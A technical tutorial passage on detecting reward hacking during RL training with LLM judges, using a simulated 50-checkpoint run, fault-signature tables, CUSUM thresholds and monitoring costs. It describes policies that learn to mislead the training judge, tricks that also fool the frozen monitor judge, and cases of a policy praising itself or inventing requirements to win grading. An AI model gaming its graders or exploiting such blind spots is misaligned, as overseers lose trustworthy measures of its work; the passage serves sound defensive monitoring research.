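The policy answers the same held-out prompts at each of 50 checkpoints. Its true pass rate p, the share of criteria that the answers really meet, rises by 0.01 per checkpoint from 0.30 to 0.60 and then stays there. The training judge accepts 20% of unmet criteria and rejects 10% of met ones. The frozen judge makes each mistake 5% of the time. With fixed error rates, their scores are straight lines in p:

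training score T = 0.20 + 0.70p

frozen score F = 0.05 + 0.90p

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) expresses the same relation in medical testing terms. Sensitivity is the share of met criteria that the judge accepts, specificity is the share of unmet criteria that it rejects, and the slope is their sum minus 1. For the training judge, the slope is 0.90 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.70.

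The run can end in four ways:

- **Healthy.** The pass rate reaches 0.60 and nothing goes wrong.
- **Judge change.** Someone edits the training judge's instructions after checkpoint 30, which adds 0.05 to every training score.
- **Exploitation.** The pass rate sticks at 0.50 from checkpoint 20. Over the next ten checkpoints, the policy learns to mislead the training judge, which comes to accept 34% of unmet criteria instead of 20%.
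- **Shared error.** The pass rate sticks at 0.50 in the same way, but the policy's trick also works on the frozen judge, which comes to accept 23% of unmet criteria instead of 5%.

| Ending | True pass rate | Training score | Frozen score | Probe scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.59 | unchanged |
| Judge change | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 | up 0.05 |
| Exploitation | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 | unchanged |
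| Shared error | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.59 | unchanged |

### What each test reports

The calibrated gap needs a line that predicts T from F. Solving the second equation for p gives p = (F − 0.05)/0.90, and putting this into the first gives:

T = 0.161 + 0.778F

In the healthy run, F ends at 0.59, so the line predicts 0.62, which matches the actual training score. Under exploitation, F ends at 0.50 and the line predicts 0.55, but the actual score is 0.62, so the calibrated gap is 0.07.

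The table shows each test's reading at the end of the run. The forecast for the final training score is 0.62, and the raw gap starts at 0.09.

| Test | Healthy | Judge change | Exploitation | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat null (change in T) | +0.21, false alarm | +0.26, alarm | +0.21, alarm | +0.21, alarm |
| Test for falls in T | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm | no alarm |
| Forecast residual | 0 | +0.05, alarm | 0 | 0 |
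| Raw gap (change from 0.09) | −0.06, false alarm | −0.01, no alarm | +0.03, alarm | −0.06, alarm |
| Calibrated gap | 0 | +0.05, alarm | +0.07, alarm | 0 |
| Probes | 0 | +0.05, alarm | 0 | 0 |

The test against the flat null raises an alarm in every column, and the test for a fall never raises one, so neither helps the engineer tell the endings apart.

The raw gap shrinks from 0.09 to 0.03 in the healthy run, so a test for any change raises a false alarm. Changing the judge brings the gap back up to 0.08, close to its starting value, so the run with the altered judge looks the most normal. A test for widening alone would avoid the false alarm and still catch exploitation, but the signal would be 0.03 instead of 0.07.

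The forecast misses the exploitation because the training judge's extra errors raise T by exactly as much as learning would have if it had not stopped. If the policy had kept improving to 0.60 while the judge's false-positive rate rose to 0.34, T would have reached 0.676 and the residual would have been about 0.06. A forecast can therefore detect exploitation that adds to normal progress, but not exploitation that replaces it.

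Yang and colleagues used a stricter sign of exploitation in their medical and science runs. They looked for a frozen score that falls while the training score rises, and they refused to interpret the size of the gap. That sign never appears in the simulated run, because the frozen score levels off at 0.50 instead of falling. The calibrated gap detects this plateau, but only by assuming that the frozen judge's error rates stay fixed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out a frozen judge whose errors change with the policy.

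The shared-error and healthy columns are identical in every row that contains numbers. Changing the threshold or adding checkpoints would not separate them.

### When one fault hides another

Engineers who diagnose machine faults call a table like this a fault signature matrix. *Residual Generation Using Physically-Based Grey-Box Recurrent Neural Networks For Engine Fault Diagnosis* (Jung, 2020) gives a useful definition for reading one: a fault is isolable from another if some test reacts to the first but not the second.

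In healthy training, the forecast residual, the calibrated gap and the probes raise no alarms. Together, these three tests can distinguish a judge change from exploitation, because the probes react only to a judge change. If the judge has changed, though, they cannot show whether the policy is also exploiting it, because the calibrated gap reacts to both and the alarms are the same either way.

The sizes of the shifts can still separate the two faults. With both present, T is 0.67 and F is 0.50, so the calibrated gap is 0.12. Subtracting the probes' rise of 0.05 leaves 0.07, the part due to exploitation. This is valid only if the judge change affects current answers as much as it affects the probes.

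*Who Drifted* monitors a product more cautiously. Once it reports that the judge has changed, it makes no claim about the product until someone recalibrates the judge.

### Sharing one false-alarm budget

Running three tests gives a healthy run three chances to raise a false alarm. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is at most 3%, because the probability that any of several events happens cannot exceed the sum of their probabilities. This holds even when the tests are related, as they are here because the forecast residual and the calibrated gap both use the training score. *Who Drifted* adds its false-alarm limits in the same way. Its product test and anchor test each have a 10% limit, so the chance of any alarm in a stream without drift is at most 20%.

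The 1% false-alarm rate has to cover the whole run. Applying a 1% test at each of 50 independent checkpoints would give a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Running three such tests at each checkpoint would raise that chance to as much as 78%.

False alarms still accumulate when each new test includes all the earlier data, but more slowly, because the results overlap. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a calculation for medical trials in which testing the growing data ten times at the usual 5% level raised the false-positive rate to nearly 20%. To bring it back to 5%, each test had to use a level of 1.07%.

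A drift monitor needs an alarm threshold that allows for all its checks. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, point out that any test with a finite average time to a false alarm will eventually raise one, so they tie the false-alarm budget to the length of monitoring. For a 1% budget over 50 checkpoints, the false-alarm rate is 0.01/50, or 0.0002 per checkpoint, and the alarm threshold is 1/0.0002, or 5,000.

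That threshold applies to a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the recent scores are if a shift has occurred than if it has not. For normally distributed noise, the test is the same as a CUSUM with these settings:

allowance k = δ/2

threshold h = ln(5,000) × σ²/δ = 8.5 × σ²/δ

Here δ is the shift the engineer wants to catch and σ is the standard deviation of the noise at one checkpoint.

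The reading guide below also needs tests for falls, which makes six tests instead of three. Each then gets a budget of 0.5%, and the threshold rises from 5,000 to 10,000. Because h depends on the logarithm of the threshold, it rises by only 8%, which is a small increase compared with the false alarms that splitting the budget prevents.

### How many checkpoints each fault needs

Suppose the mean training, frozen and probe scores each have noise of 0.01 per checkpoint. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the usual formula for the noise in a pass rate, √(p(1 − p)/N), where N is the number of independent verdicts. At a score of 0.62, noise of 0.01 corresponds to about 2,400 verdicts.

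The paper also separates two kinds of noise. One comes from sampling different answers to the same question, and the other from the choice of questions. Comparing checkpoints on the same prompts removes most of the second kind.

The calibrated gap combines two noisy scores. If their noise is independent, the gap's standard deviation is 0.01 × √(1 + 0.778²), or 0.0127. If both judges score the same answers and the noise in their scores has a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation falls to about 0.006. The table uses the larger figure.

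Each CUSUM is set to detect a rise of 0.02, so its allowance is 0.01. The forecast test has an extra allowance of 0.02 because healthy runs of the same recipe can have different ceilings.

| Fault | Test | Shift | Added to the total per checkpoint | Threshold h | Checkpoints to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge change | Probes | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.043 | 2 |
| Judge change | Calibrated gap | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.068 | 2 |
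| Judge change | Forecast residual | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.043 | 3 |
| Exploitation | Calibrated gap | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.068 | 2 |
| Shared error | Any of the three | 0 | 0 | – | never |

These delays assume that a fault arrives at full size. In this run, exploitation instead grows by 0.007 per checkpoint. Without noise, the calibrated-gap test would raise an alarm at the sixth checkpoint after the start, when the gap is 0.042. By then, the training judge would accept 28% of unmet criteria.

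Halving the shift roughly quadruples the detection delay, a pattern that Shekhar and Ramdas also found in simulations. A test tuned to detect a shift of 0.01 needs about 18 checkpoints with the probes and 28 with the calibrated gap. The forecast test would never reliably detect a shift that small because it is below the test's margin.

All these figures assume that noise is independent from one checkpoint to the next. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) gives an approximate correction, which multiplies the variance by 1 plus twice the sum of the correlations between each error and the later ones. If half of each error carries over to the next, the variance triples, as it did for the forecast residuals.

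Tripling h to match would lengthen the delay for a full-sized exploitation fault from two checkpoints to four. A shift of 0.01 in the calibrated gap would then take about 82 checkpoints to detect, longer than the whole run. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) also reports that wrong assumptions about correlated noise can make a detector useless for weak changes but hardly matter for strong ones.

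### Where the calibration line comes from

The delays also depend on the engineer knowing the line T = 0.161 + 0.778F exactly. In practice, estimating it may be the hardest part of the procedure.

One option is to fit the line to the mean scores from the first ten checkpoints. F rises only from 0.32 to 0.40 over those checkpoints, and extending the line to F = 0.59 gives a standard error of about 0.036. That is half the size of the exploitation signal, and averaging over later checkpoints doesn't reduce it because they are all compared with the same line.

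Comparing the two judges' individual verdicts gives a more precise line, but that method treats the frozen judge as always right, and here the frozen judge is wrong 5% of the time. Over the healthy run, the training judge goes from accepting 21.5% of the criteria that the frozen judge rejects to accepting 25.1%, although neither judge changes. This happens because, as the answers improve, a larger share of the frozen judge's rejections are mistakes, and the training judge is right to accept those criteria.

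If the two judges' mistakes are otherwise unrelated, a line based on the early verdicts would predict a final training score of 0.574 instead of 0.62. The healthy run would then have a calibrated gap of 0.046, almost as large as the one caused by the judge change.

Human labels avoid this bias because the engineer can measure both judges' error rates against them. With 1,000 independently labelled criteria from the start of the run, the standard error of the predicted final score is about 0.014. That is still larger than the noise at a single checkpoint, so the engineer should add it to the test's margin, as with the forecast.

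Reusing such labels assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every model it assesses, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance. In training, each checkpoint is effectively a new model. The paper also warns that corrections become unstable when the slope is small. If the slope were 0.10, an error of 0.01 in the judge's score would become an error of 0.10 in the estimated pass rate.

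The frozen judge in this example is unusually accurate. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical experts, the weak training judge scored 76.3 out of 100 for agreement, the strong one 80.2, and the three panel judges between 79.7 and 80.9.

The method still works with a less accurate frozen judge, provided the engineer has measured the judge's error rates correctly. If the judge's slope were 0.50 instead of 0.90, the calibrated gap under exploitation would still be 0.07, but the noise would rise to about 0.017 and the alarm would take three checkpoints instead of two. Error rates that change during training are a much bigger problem than high but constant ones.

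### Reading the alarms together

The next table presents the results as a guide. "High" means a test raised an alarm for a rise, "low" means it raised one for a fall, and "quiet" means it raised no alarm.

| Forecast residual | Calibrated gap | Probes | Likely cause | What to inspect next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quiet | quiet | quiet | Healthy training or shared error | A random sample of answers, with human reviewers |
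| high | quiet | quiet | Faster learning than predicted, or shared error | Problems with answer keys, then a human audit |
| low | quiet | quiet | Learning has stalled or collapsed | The frozen score, answer lengths and recent answers |
| quiet | high | quiet | Exploitation in place of learning | Criteria that only the training judge accepts |
| high | high | quiet | Exploitation on top of learning | The same criteria |
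| high | high | high | A more lenient judge, possibly with exploitation | The judge's version and instructions, then the gap minus the probe shift |
| low | low | low | A harsher judge | The judge's version and instructions |
| low | quiet | low | A harsher judge that hides exploitation | The gap minus the probe shift |

The last row can occur if the judge scoring the exploiting policy becomes 0.07 harsher. The training score then falls to 0.55, exactly the value the line gives for a frozen score of 0.50. The calibrated gap shows the exploitation only after subtracting the probe shift of −0.07.

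When the calibrated gap alone is high, the engineer should first rule out a small judge change. If both judges score the same answers, the gap's noise is about 0.006 and the test can detect a judge change of 0.01 in seven checkpoints. The probes need 18 checkpoints to detect the same change, so for the 11 checkpoints in between, it would look like exploitation.

*Who Drifted* handles this with its waiting period, and in its experiments a longer wait did not increase false reports of a judge change. Re-scoring the probes immediately is faster, and ten extra passes reduce their noise from 0.01 to about 0.003. That should be enough to reveal a shift of 0.01 if the baseline is more precise still.

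A judge may also have changed on only one topic, such as answers about code. *Who Drifted* pools its anchors across topics, so it has less power to detect such a change. Breaking down the probe scores by topic may reveal it.

If the probes are unchanged, the disputed criteria are the best place to look. Yang and colleagues examined the criteria that the training judge accepted and the frozen judge rejected, and found signs that the policy was using templates. An engineer can also search high-scoring answers from before and after the alarm for a feature that has become common, as Wang and colleagues did when dating onsets in CHERRL.

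A general benchmark may give false reassurance. In CHERRL, the instruction-following policy that learned to praise itself did much worse on its own task than the policy trained without a bonus, but scored higher on Arena-Hard (10.5 against 8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the model judging Arena-Hard has preferences similar to those the policy had learned to exploit.

Even when none of the three tests detects drift, someone still has to read answers. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, the policy learned to add requirements that the user had never asked for and then meet them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and penalised the competing answer for ignoring them. A person can spot this by comparing the answer with the original request.

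### What each baseline costs

Yang and colleagues list the prices of their two judges. GPT-4o-mini, the training judge, cost $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the frozen judge, cost $3 and $15. If grading one answer takes 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the training judge costs $0.00075 per answer and the frozen judge costs $0.0165.

| Baseline | Work at each checkpoint | Cost over 50 checkpoints |
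|---|---|---|
| Forecast residual | The policy writes 1,000 answers and the training judge scores them | $37.50, plus the computing time to write the answers |
| Calibrated gap | The frozen judge scores the same 1,000 answers | $825 more |
| Probes | The training judge scores 200 stored answers | $7.50 |

The first two baselines use the same answers, so an engineer who already runs the forecast pays extra only for the frozen judge's scores. Scoring all 16,000 answers that Khatri and colleagues collected at each checkpoint would cost $264 each time, or $13,200 over the run. A sample of 1,000 answers is enough here because judging each on 12 criteria gives 12,000 verdicts, five times the number needed for noise of 0.01 if the verdicts were independent.

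The full monitor in *Who Drifted* costs about 64% as much as having its stronger judge score every answer. A cheaper version costs 21% as much but misses most declines in the product's quality.

These prices exclude human labels, which the calibration needs and which are the only way to detect shared error on questions without answer keys. In the shared-error ending, the frozen score implies a pass rate of 0.60, but the true rate is 0.50. Detecting that difference with 80% probability and a 1% chance of a false alarm takes about 250 independent human verdicts. With 12 criteria per answer, 21 answers would supply enough verdicts, but verdicts on the same answer are probably correlated, so 60 answers would be safer. At ten minutes per answer, each audit would take ten hours.
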